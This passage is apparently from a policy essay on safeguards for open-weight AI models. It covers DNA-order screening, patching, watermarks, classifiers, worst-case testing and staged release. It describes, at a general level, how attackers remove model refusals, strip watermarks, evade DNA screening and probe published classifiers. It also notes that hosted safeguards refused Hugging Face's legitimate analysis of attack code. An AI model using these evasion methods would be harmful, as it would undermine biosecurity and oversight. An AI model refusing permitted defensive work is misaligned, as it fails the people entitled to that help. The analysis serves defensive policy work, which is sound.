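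A reader raised this problem in response to Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong, and someone replied that removal would still help because the model would have to read a lot of virology before it could work out how to make a weapon. The developer of a closed model could notice this material in the prompt and intervene, but nobody would be monitoring the prompts given to an open-weight model. The attacker would still have to supply the material and pay for the extra computation, which might stop a casual user but probably not a well-funded group.

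## Safeguards placed outside the model

Someone who restores the virology knowledge missing from a model still needs physical genetic material to make a virus, and that material is usually ordered from a company. A check at that company works whichever model the customer used. Other harms also depend on steps outside the model. A hacker needs a flaw that the victim hasn't fixed, and a person who fakes a video needs somewhere to post it.

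A safeguard placed outside the model does little if attackers can go around the step it guards, or if the people checking at that step can't tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

### How a supplier screens a DNA order

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can send a supplier its sequence as a string of letters, one for each building block, or *nucleotide*. The supplier makes the DNA and ships it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step, where a digital sequence becomes physical material, as the key chokepoint for stopping misuse. Suppliers began screening orders in the late 2000s, after someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 from a company that hadn't adequately vetted the purchase.

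*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent British, American and international standards and finds that they largely agree on how to check customers. With the sequence check added, the process looks like this:

1. The supplier verifies the identity of every customer.
2. Software compares the sequence, stretch by stretch, with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
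3. If a stretch matches, the supplier treats it as a *sequence of concern* and checks that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it.
4. The supplier ships the order or refuses it, and may report it to the authorities.

Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so a screen that flagged every resemblance would delay a lot of ordinary research. The British guidance reduces this problem by excluding sequences that also occur in an unregulated organism, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. After a false positive, the customer usually has to answer some questions and wait longer.

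### What the screens miss

Matching works when a threat resembles something already in the database. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its dangerous function, or help someone split a design into parts that each look harmless. Major suppliers updated their methods after studies showed that redesigned proteins could evade detection. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites later tests of the updated software, which found that performance varied between tools and that redesigned fragments were still hard to detect.

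Older weaknesses in screening may matter more. In one test, a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct its genome. Membership of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening, made almost no difference. Twelve of the 13 suppliers that belonged to it shipped, as did 24 of the 25 others. The test shows that a company can screen its orders and still send dangerous material to a customer it should have questioned. It doesn't show that a novice could have made the virus, because turning fragments into a working virus takes a laboratory and considerable skill.

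Screening would catch more divided orders if it checked each order against others, but Zakaria and colleagues describe methods for doing this as being at an early stage. To catch orders divided among several companies, suppliers would also have to share information about what their customers buy, which a drug company may consider a trade secret.

Developers of biological AI tools could help by watermarking their output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could use the watermark to recognise a design from a participating tool. An attacker would prefer a tool that doesn't add one, so a supplier could infer little about an order's safety from a missing watermark.

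### Who has to screen in late 2026

None of the governments in the table yet requires every supplier to screen every order.

| Place | Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded life scientists must buy from suppliers that screen | Issued on 5 November 2026, with full force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and customers | Published in October 2024, voluntary |
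| European Union | Duty on every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Duty to screen, within a wider bill on gene technology | Stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
| China and India | No national policy | Some large Chinese suppliers have joined the consortium |

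The EU's timetable could slip. Health ministers were still holding their first debate on the regulation in June 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported.

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The new policy requires suppliers to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. NIST will also test suppliers with realistic suspicious orders. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that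 about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to private customers.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed to other gaps, according to reporting by the journal *Science* relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about people who buy short pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that people can alter existing DNA without ordering a whole sequence. NIST may also lack the money to do this work on time.

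Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is probably higher than this suggests, since the largest suppliers commonly screen and some companies may screen without advertising it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily find out which suppliers might let an order through. But this secrecy also makes it harder for the public to know whether screening works, which is a reason to have an agency test suppliers confidentially.

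The cost of screening seems modest. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and notes that suppliers can use free, open-source screening tools. The benefit depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows well. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Compulsory screening would cost the publisher of an open-weight model nothing, unlike most of the measures that AI companies support.

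### What a DNA supplier controls

A supplier that screens its orders can turn a customer away, but it needs no control over the customer's model or computer. The American policy requires the supplier to keep records for at least eight years.

*Benchtop synthesisers*, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, are a harder case. Under the new American policy, a machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited offline use allowed under conditions that NIST verifies. As with an AI chip that needs a licence, the owner could lose the use of the machine if the screener closed. This is easier to justify for a synthesiser than for a general-purpose chip, because the dangerous step is the only thing a synthesiser does. However, the rule covers only new machines, and manufacturers don't have to buy back the many already in use.

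Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening rules could entrench large suppliers. Public standards and free tools reduce that risk.

### Finding and patching software flaws

In cybersecurity, attackers need a flaw to exploit. A *patch* is a change to a program that removes a flaw. Once a hospital has installed the patch, attackers can't use that flaw against the hospital whichever model they use, so nobody has to monitor or restrict their model.

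AI can do much of the work of finding and patching software flaws. In a contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, concluded in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and patched 43. The contest didn't cover getting people to install the patches, which is often the slowest part of the work.

Publishing a patch can temporarily increase the danger. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack machines that still run the old one. Microsoft published a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. On 12 May, the WannaCry worm spread through unpatched machines and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England.

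Organisations have reasons to delay installing patches. A hospital has to check that a patch won't stop its equipment from working, and it may have to take a scanner out of use to install one. Some devices never get a patch because the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting them, and a firmware lock can prevent the hospital from writing its own. A rule that lets owners repair their devices can therefore also improve security.

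Evidence from 2026 shows that defenders have become much better at finding flaws, but not that they are keeping up overall. New AI models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Each vulnerability needs a patch, often from a small team of volunteers, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Attackers benefit from the same progress. Even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration attack from Amazon's report on Fable 5.

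Hugging Face analyzed the July intrusion quickly, which is encouraging, but the intruder had already got in. A better measure of whether defenders are keeping up would be the share of machines still running a vulnerable version 30 days after its patch comes out. A regulator could collect that figure for hospitals and power companies without examining any AI models.

A developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This needs central control because it only works while the weights stay private, but the resulting patches keep working afterwards. The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so defenders may have only months to find the flaws and get the patches installed before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

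### Removing harmful models from sharing sites

People who want abusive images often use a model that someone else has modified to produce them. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. Removing such a model from a sharing site mainly hinders people who couldn't have modified one themselves.

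Hosting sites have a stronger case for removing a model when its name, description or training data shows that its maker intended it for abuse than when it merely lacks refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with their safeguards removed appeared after its release, and that Hugging Face offers thousands of such models in all. Some of their users want help with crimes. Others write violent fiction, study tampering or analyse attack code, a task that hosted models had refused to do for Hugging Face itself. A site that removed all these models would hinder this work, while a determined criminal could strip the refusals from the original model again.

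Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, describes what each company in the chain can do about sexual images made without the subject's consent. The model's developer can screen the training data, a model-sharing site can enforce rules against models tailored to produce such images, and a social network can limit the images' spread. No single company has to control the whole chain, but each may assume that another will act.

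Companies that build products have the most direct control over ordinary users. A company that builds a photo editor with an open-weight image model can block requests to undress people, let victims report pictures, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. Regulators can hold the company responsible if it doesn't, as they can with nudification apps. Someone who runs the same model at home avoids these controls, but has to find the model, install it and learn to use it.

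### Signed records for genuine media

It may be easier to show that a genuine photograph is genuine than to detect every fake. C2PA, a standard developed by technology and media companies, attaches a signed history to a picture, video or recording:

1. When someone takes a photograph, the camera calculates a hash of the image and signs it, along with details such as the time, using a private key.
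2. If the photographer crops the picture in a compatible program, the program adds a signed record of the change.
3. A viewer's software calculates the hash again and verifies the signatures. If anyone has changed the picture without recording it, the hashes don't match.

The method does not need the cooperation of people who make fakes, so it works however many open-weight image models exist. Camera makers and the organisations that certify their keys must protect those keys. They can also revoke a certificate, which would cast doubt on honest photographers' pictures, but this gives them no power over anyone's AI model.

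A signature shows where a file came from, but a signed photograph can still mislead if the photographer staged the scene or pointed the camera at a screen. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image from another source. Many genuine pictures also have no signature, because the camera is old or a website removed the signature on upload. Treating every unsigned picture as fake would therefore be a serious mistake, and would especially harm witnesses who film on cheap phones or remove the signature to protect themselves.

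Signed records mainly protect news organisations, courts and others who check them. They do little for someone whose classmates share a fake nude picture of them, because it can humiliate them even if everyone knows it is fake.

### Why people can remove watermarks from open models

Watermarks label the artificial material instead, and they depend much more on the user's cooperation. Many programs for open image models add the watermark in a separate step after the model makes the picture, and the user can delete that step.

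A developer can train the watermark into the model's *decoder*, the part that turns the model's internal activity into pixels. But the user can fine-tune the decoder to remove the watermark, or replace it with a decoder that doesn't add one. The user can also leave the model unchanged and run the finished picture through a second model that redraws it with slight changes, which may prevent the detector from finding the watermark.

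Text leaves less room for a hidden watermark, and rewording can destroy it. Partnership on AI concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet embed a watermark directly in a language model's weights. OpenStamp, described earlier, has since done so, but a user can still ask an unwatermarked model to paraphrase the watermarked text.

Watermarks are still useful when people don't try to remove them, which is probably true of most users of popular image apps. Finding a watermark is good evidence that AI made the picture. If a detector finds none, the picture could be a photograph or an AI image whose watermark someone took a few minutes to remove.

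### Classifiers that local operators can run

A school or clinic that runs an open-weight model can add its own safety classifier. Partnership on AI cites the example of Llama Guard, which Meta publishes so that developers can filter requests and answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, published in October 2025, lets the operator write the rules in ordinary language.

These classifiers have some advantages over a provider's. A clinic can test one on its own questions before using it, find out which harmless ones it blocks, and change the rules. If the classifier stopped doctors from asking about lethal doses, the clinic could fix it that afternoon. No conversation has to leave the building, and the classifier will keep working if its publisher closes.

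Publication also helps attackers, who can practise on their own copy until they find a request that gets through. The operator can reduce this risk by changing the rules or adding a second check that outsiders haven't seen. The operator also has to install updates, which a small clinic may neglect.

The operator chooses whether to run the classifier, so it protects people the operator wants to protect: pupils, patients, employees, and the operator itself if an agent receives a malicious instruction. A criminal who operates the model will leave the classifier out.

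### Signed model files

The breach of Hugging Face raised the possibility that an intruder could replace a popular model with an altered one. Digital signatures let users detect such a change. The developer calculates a hash for each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes with a private key. After downloading the model, a user checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list. The check works offline and on a copy from any site, so users don't have to trust the site.

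The developer has to keep the private key secret, because a thief could use it to sign a malicious version. But the developer can't use the key to watch users or switch off their copies. A hospital that fine-tunes the model can sign its version with its own key, and its clinics can then check that they have that version.

A valid signature shows only that the file is the one the signer published. If the developer trained a harmful behaviour into the model, the signature will still be valid. Like a local classifier, signing protects users who want to be safe, in this case from someone tampering with the model on its way to them.

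### Harms with no later checkpoint

All these safeguards depend on something happening after the model answers, such as an order, a break-in or a post, but some harms involve no such step. Someone who makes abuse images at home and never shares them uses no sharing site or social network after downloading the model. A chatbot that encourages a lonely user to self-harm can do the damage during the conversation. In such cases, the safeguards the developer builds into the model before release matter more, as does help from people around the user.

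For other harms, a checkpoint exists, but the people who run it see too little. A fraudster who uses a model to write convincing messages still needs the victim to send money, so a bank can delay a suspicious transfer. But the victim may insist on the payment, and the bank can't read the messages that persuaded them. Even in biology, DNA suppliers can't detect an attacker who starts with existing material.

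### Defences that take years to build

Monrad and colleagues, who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, have set targets for 2030. They want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines for making it to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The targets are ambitious given how few suppliers visibly screen today, and meeting them would still leave gaps that a patient attacker could exploit.

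Gronvall therefore wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness as well, which would also help in a natural pandemic. These take years too, which is partly why Amodei thinks attack outpaces defence in biology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) similarly argues that technical barriers to producing harmful agents are falling faster than oversight can adapt.

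A developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon. If it did so in December 2026, people could use the model for about ten months before the American screening policy took full effect, and for at least three years before Sentinel Bio's deadline.

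## Deciding which safeguard a given model needs

Developers can't wait until every hospital has patched its machines and every DNA supplier screens its orders. They have to decide now whether to publish a finished model or keep it on their own servers, and a regulator may have to decide whether to let them publish. Five steps, taken in this order, lead to a choice:

1. Test what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.
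2. Compare the result with what people can already get.
3. Estimate how much misuse central control would prevent.
4. Subtract what that control would cost.
5. Choose between publishing, hosting and a mixture of the two.

The early steps can make the later ones unnecessary. If a model can't do anything dangerous even after tampering, nobody needs to control it.

### Testing the worst case

An ordinary safety test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, which matters little if users can remove the refusals. *Worst-case testing* instead measures what a capable attacker could do with the model after altering it.

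In the best-known example, OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They retrained one version to refuse almost nothing, without harming its general ability, and gave others extra training in biology or cybersecurity.

OpenAI reports that its safety advisory group reviewed the tests of the altered model and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, that threshold means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model beat o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already placed below the threshold, only once and by a single point. In cybersecurity it never did better than o3, and neither model could break into any of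 the simulated networks without hints.

The company that wanted to publish the model also ran most of the tests, although an outside organisation, SecureBio, helped with some of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with better tools or more data might get further.

Government institutes have since tested much stronger open-weight models, but less severely. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government, examined GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused in ten practical tasks that asked it to develop attack code. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. CAISI left the trained refusals in place,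 so an attacker who removed them could get more help than these results suggest.

In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 together and published the results four days before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected companies. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, which means an attacker would have had few refusals to remove.

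But a worst-case test has to try to improve the model's skills as well as remove its refusals. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.AI made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. This raised the model's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, from 24.4% to 54.4%. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public for two months by then, so anyone with Z.AI's skill, data and chips could have done the same. Some governments have those resources, though few criminals do. By contrast, OpenAI's extra training had barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, so testers can't assume that one model's result will hold for the next. They should also state how large a budget they assumed the attacker had.

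### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A model that does badly in a worst-case test can still add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. This added danger, or marginal risk, depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison, and developers and critics have reasons to prefer different ones.

Wallace and colleagues compared an altered gpt-oss with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3. The altered model was generally the best open-weight model at biology, though on most tests some existing model came close to the version that OpenAI planned to release. It was usually worse than o3. A developer that wants to publish its model will naturally prefer the comparison with o3. However, the o3 in the biology tests was a special version without refusals, which OpenAI's customers couldn't use. Wallace and colleagues chose it to represent the most that someone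 might get by tricking the ordinary o3 or by splitting a dangerous question into harmless parts. A real attacker would probably get less, and OpenAI might notice the attempt and close the account.

The comparison with other open models was biased in the other direction. OpenAI had altered gpt-oss but not the other models, so the others looked weaker than they would have been if an attacker had altered them.

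When the two institutes compared Kimi K3 with American models, they turned off the separate safeguards around the American models, such as classifiers, to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 came out far behind. But a criminal who signs up for one of those American models gets the version with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 could therefore be more useful to that criminal for writing attack code, even though it is less capable.

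The most sensible baseline is usually the best open-weight model already public, modified in the same way as the new one, because no one can block an attacker from using it. Hosted models should count toward the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get past their safeguards.

This baseline can miss risk that builds up over many small releases. If ten developers in turn publish a model that scores three points higher than the best open one before it, each can truthfully say that its release added little, but together they have raised the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider *absolute risk*, the total danger a model poses, as well as marginal risk. A regulator could keep the same baseline for a year at a time, or set a ceiling that no release may exceed, whatever else is available. But once somebody outside the regulator's reach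 has published a model above the ceiling, enforcing the ceiling against everyone else prevents much less harm.

### How far open-weight models trail

The capabilities already available to the public change every few months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as a hosted model from four months earlier, but on long attacks against simulated networks it only matched one from almost seven months earlier.

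Later estimates are similar. Barry assessed GLM-5.3 for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI has also measured the lag in general ability, and its *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

| Ability | Lag in months | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber skills, open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 | AISI |
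| Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| General ability, since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 | Epoch AI |

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number doesn't show which abilities lag. The size of the lag also depends on how it is measured. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated 32-step attack, and Kimi K3 completed it in July, which suggests a lag of only three months. But Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the most capable hosted models succeeded six or seven times. A criminal who can keep trying may care most about the first success, but one who must avoid setting off alarms needs a reliable model.

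A lower price can partly make up for a lag in capability. AISI estimates that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was considerably less capable at this task, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### What a few months are worth to defenders

The value of this lag to defenders depends on how much they can finish before attackers can download a model as good as today's best hosted ones.

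Suppose a software company needs 60 days to fix a flaw and a hospital needs another 45 to install the patch, for a total of 105 days. A lag of four months, or about 120 days, leaves defenders 15 days to find the flaw. A lag of seven months, or about 210 days, leaves them 105 days, seven times as long.

The time helps a clinic much less if its scanner will never get another patch, and it helps little against a new virus. It also helps only if the people who maintain important software can use the hosted models. If the models' safeguards block them from analysing attack code, as happened to Hugging Face, some of the time is lost.

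Defenders may soon need the time badly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that two hosted models, tested without their cyber safeguards, broke into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI announced the result on 1 December 2026, so with its estimated lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model with the same ability would appear between April and July 2027. That is a rough guide at best, because AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in hosted ones.

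### How much misuse central control prevents

Keeping a model on a company's servers stops misuse only if the people it turns away don't simply use something else. A simple estimate multiplies three shares:

$$\text{misuse prevented}=p\times s\times k$$

- $p$ is the share of attempted misuse that passes through the controlled service.
- $s$ is the share of those attempts that the service stops.
- $k$ is the share of the people stopped who don't switch to another model.

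Suppose that 60% of attempts pass through the service, that it stops 90% of them, and that half the people it stops give up. If nine in ten switch instead, the result is much smaller:

$$0.6\times0.9\times0.5=27\%\qquad\qquad 0.6\times0.9\times0.1=5.4\%$$

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them well, but they show where effort would help most. A classifier that stopped every attempt would raise the first result only to 30% and the second to 6%. The lag of open-weight models largely determines $k$, because people can switch easily only when another model offers the same help.

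The formula leaves out severity. For example, 100 attempts might include 98 by amateurs who would each do one unit of harm and two by experts who would each do 100. If central control stops 27 of the amateurs and neither expert, it prevents 27% of the attempts but only 9% of the harm. This is a realistic worry because experts are probably better at evading a classifier and at running a model themselves.

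Other omitted factors favour central control. Someone who switches models may have to settle for a weaker one or spend weeks setting it up. Logs can help the police find an attacker whom the classifier missed, and some people may never try an attack because they expect to be caught.

### Subtracting the costs

Central control should get credit only for preventing misuse that other safeguards would have missed. If patched software would have stopped a third of the attacks anyway, the 27% in the first example falls to 18%.

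The drawbacks of central control are hard to subtract from its benefits, since they include higher prices, blocked questions, lost research and dependence on one company. It is easier to ask how much damage the prevented attacks would have to do to justify the control. Suppose that hosting a model instead of publishing it costs its users $50 million a year, and that criminals would otherwise attempt 100 attacks with it. If control prevents 27 of them, it is worth the cost when the average prevented attack would have done more than about $1.9 million of damage. If it prevents 5.4, the threshold is about $9.3 million. Few spam campaigns do that much damage, but an attack on a hospital network might, and a pandemic would do far more.

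The $50 million doesn't include losses that have no price, such as when a researcher can't repeat an experiment or a country depends on a foreign provider. A regulator should list these losses separately.

### Staged release

A developer can put off the choice between publishing a finished model and hosting it. In a *staged release*, it controls access at first and publishes the weights after testing. Casper and colleagues value this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before the weights are public.

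The controlled stage of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 release in August 2026 was due to last only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying an open release. By the day of the announcement, Z.AI's models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

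Two weeks was enough to run tests and warn some of the affected projects, but probably not to get many patches installed. In the earlier illustration, a patch took 105 days to reach a hospital. Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model in November so that researchers could develop protections against hacking (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Amodei said the delay could grow if progress by January was not satisfactory. Z.AI had more reason to wait, since it couldn't add protections later to copies people had downloaded.

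A controlled stage is most useful if the developer announces beforehand what result would make it keep the weights private. Otherwise, commercial pressure may lead it to release them on schedule whatever it finds. The developer should also be cautious about treating a lack of misuse during the stage as evidence of safety, because a patient criminal who knows the release date will wait to download the weights.

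### A small image model

Suppose a start-up has trained an image generator that runs on a laptop. In the worst case, someone fine-tunes it to make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. People already do this with other open-weight models, so unless the new one is much more realistic or easier to adapt, its marginal risk is small. Most people turned away by a hosted version could switch to an existing model, which makes the 5.4% estimate more plausible than the 27%. Hosting would also prevent artists from adapting the model and keeping their work on their own machines.

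The start-up should publish the weights, but only after removing abusive images from the training data and testing how easily fine-tuning restores the ability to make them. It should take both steps even though worse models exist, because the harm is severe and the start-up can take them before release without controlling anybody. App makers and sharing sites would still have to act against abuse afterwards.

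If the tests showed that the model could make convincing fakes of a real person much more easily than any open model could, the start-up should instead host the model until it has removed or greatly weakened that ability.

### A coding model near the frontier

GLM-5.3 would be a good example of the second case if its weights were still private. In Z.AI's own tests, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. It adds nothing to what the best hosted models can do, but it is well ahead of the other open models.

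People disagree about how much that step matters. After Z.AI announced the model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably speed up attacks significantly. The warning deserves attention even though OpenAI sells a competing hosted model, because OpenAI's own test agents had just broken into Hugging Face. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be smaller than feared, because Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 ExploitBench tasks. That result is reassuring about Kimi K3, but much less so about a model that scores 22 points higher.

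Central control would be fairly effective here for a limited time, because a criminal whom the service refused could switch only to a weaker open model, at least until another developer caught up. Keeping the weights private permanently would seriously hamper defenders, who also need capable models that they can run on their own machines, as Hugging Face did.

A staged release is therefore the best choice, with a controlled stage lasting months. During that stage, the developer should give the maintainers of important software free access to the model and run a worst-case test that includes further training. It can publish the weights once maintainers have fixed the most serious flaws the model finds and users have had time to install the patches. If a comparable open model appears first, further delay will achieve little. The developer should keep the weights private for longer if an altered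 version could reliably break into a well-defended network, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's test.

Z.AI could reply that a rival might publish first and take its customers. A government that wants longer stages would have to apply the same rule to every developer it can reach, but the current US review of new models is voluntary.

### A model with serious biological ability

Suppose, finally, that a worst-case test finds a model could give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus, and no open-weight model offers similar help. gpt-oss was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, but developers can no longer count on their models being worse than experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperform people with doctorates on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and on solving problems in the laboratory. Good scores don't prove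 that a novice could make a weapon, but they make it harder to be confident that a novice couldn't.

As long as no other model has the ability, everyone who wants to misuse it has to go through the controlled service and has nowhere to switch. If the service still stops 90% of attempts, the estimate becomes

$$1\times0.9\times1=90\%$$

The developer should keep these weights private, host the model with strict classifiers, and give vetted laboratories wider access. This puts biologists without an institution at a real disadvantage, but even a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic could outweigh that. The developer must also protect the weights from theft, which would immediately lower the estimate.

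The developer could still publish a version with the dangerous knowledge removed. Filtering has worked well in some experiments and hardly at all for gpt-oss, so the developer would need to show that the altered version stayed safe after a determined attacker tried to retrain it and gave it the missing papers. Ordinary biologists could then use most of the model's abilities on their own machines.

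The hardest case is when somebody else publishes an equally dangerous model. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by only about four months in general ability, so this could happen before governments make DNA-order screening compulsory. Keeping the first model private would then prevent much less harm, because people could use the published one. It would still be wise to delay releasing the private model, since it might be cheaper to run or easier to use, and its release couldn't be reversed. But most of the effort should move to screening, vaccines and other defences that work whichever model an attacker has.

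Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if the United States abandons open-weight models, more dangerous ones from China will spread instead. Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. If those standards included a worst-case test in biology, developers would have a reason to learn how to remove dangerous knowledge, and users abroad would have a safer model to choose. A criminal would still prefer the dangerous one, so keeping such a model private would remain just as important.
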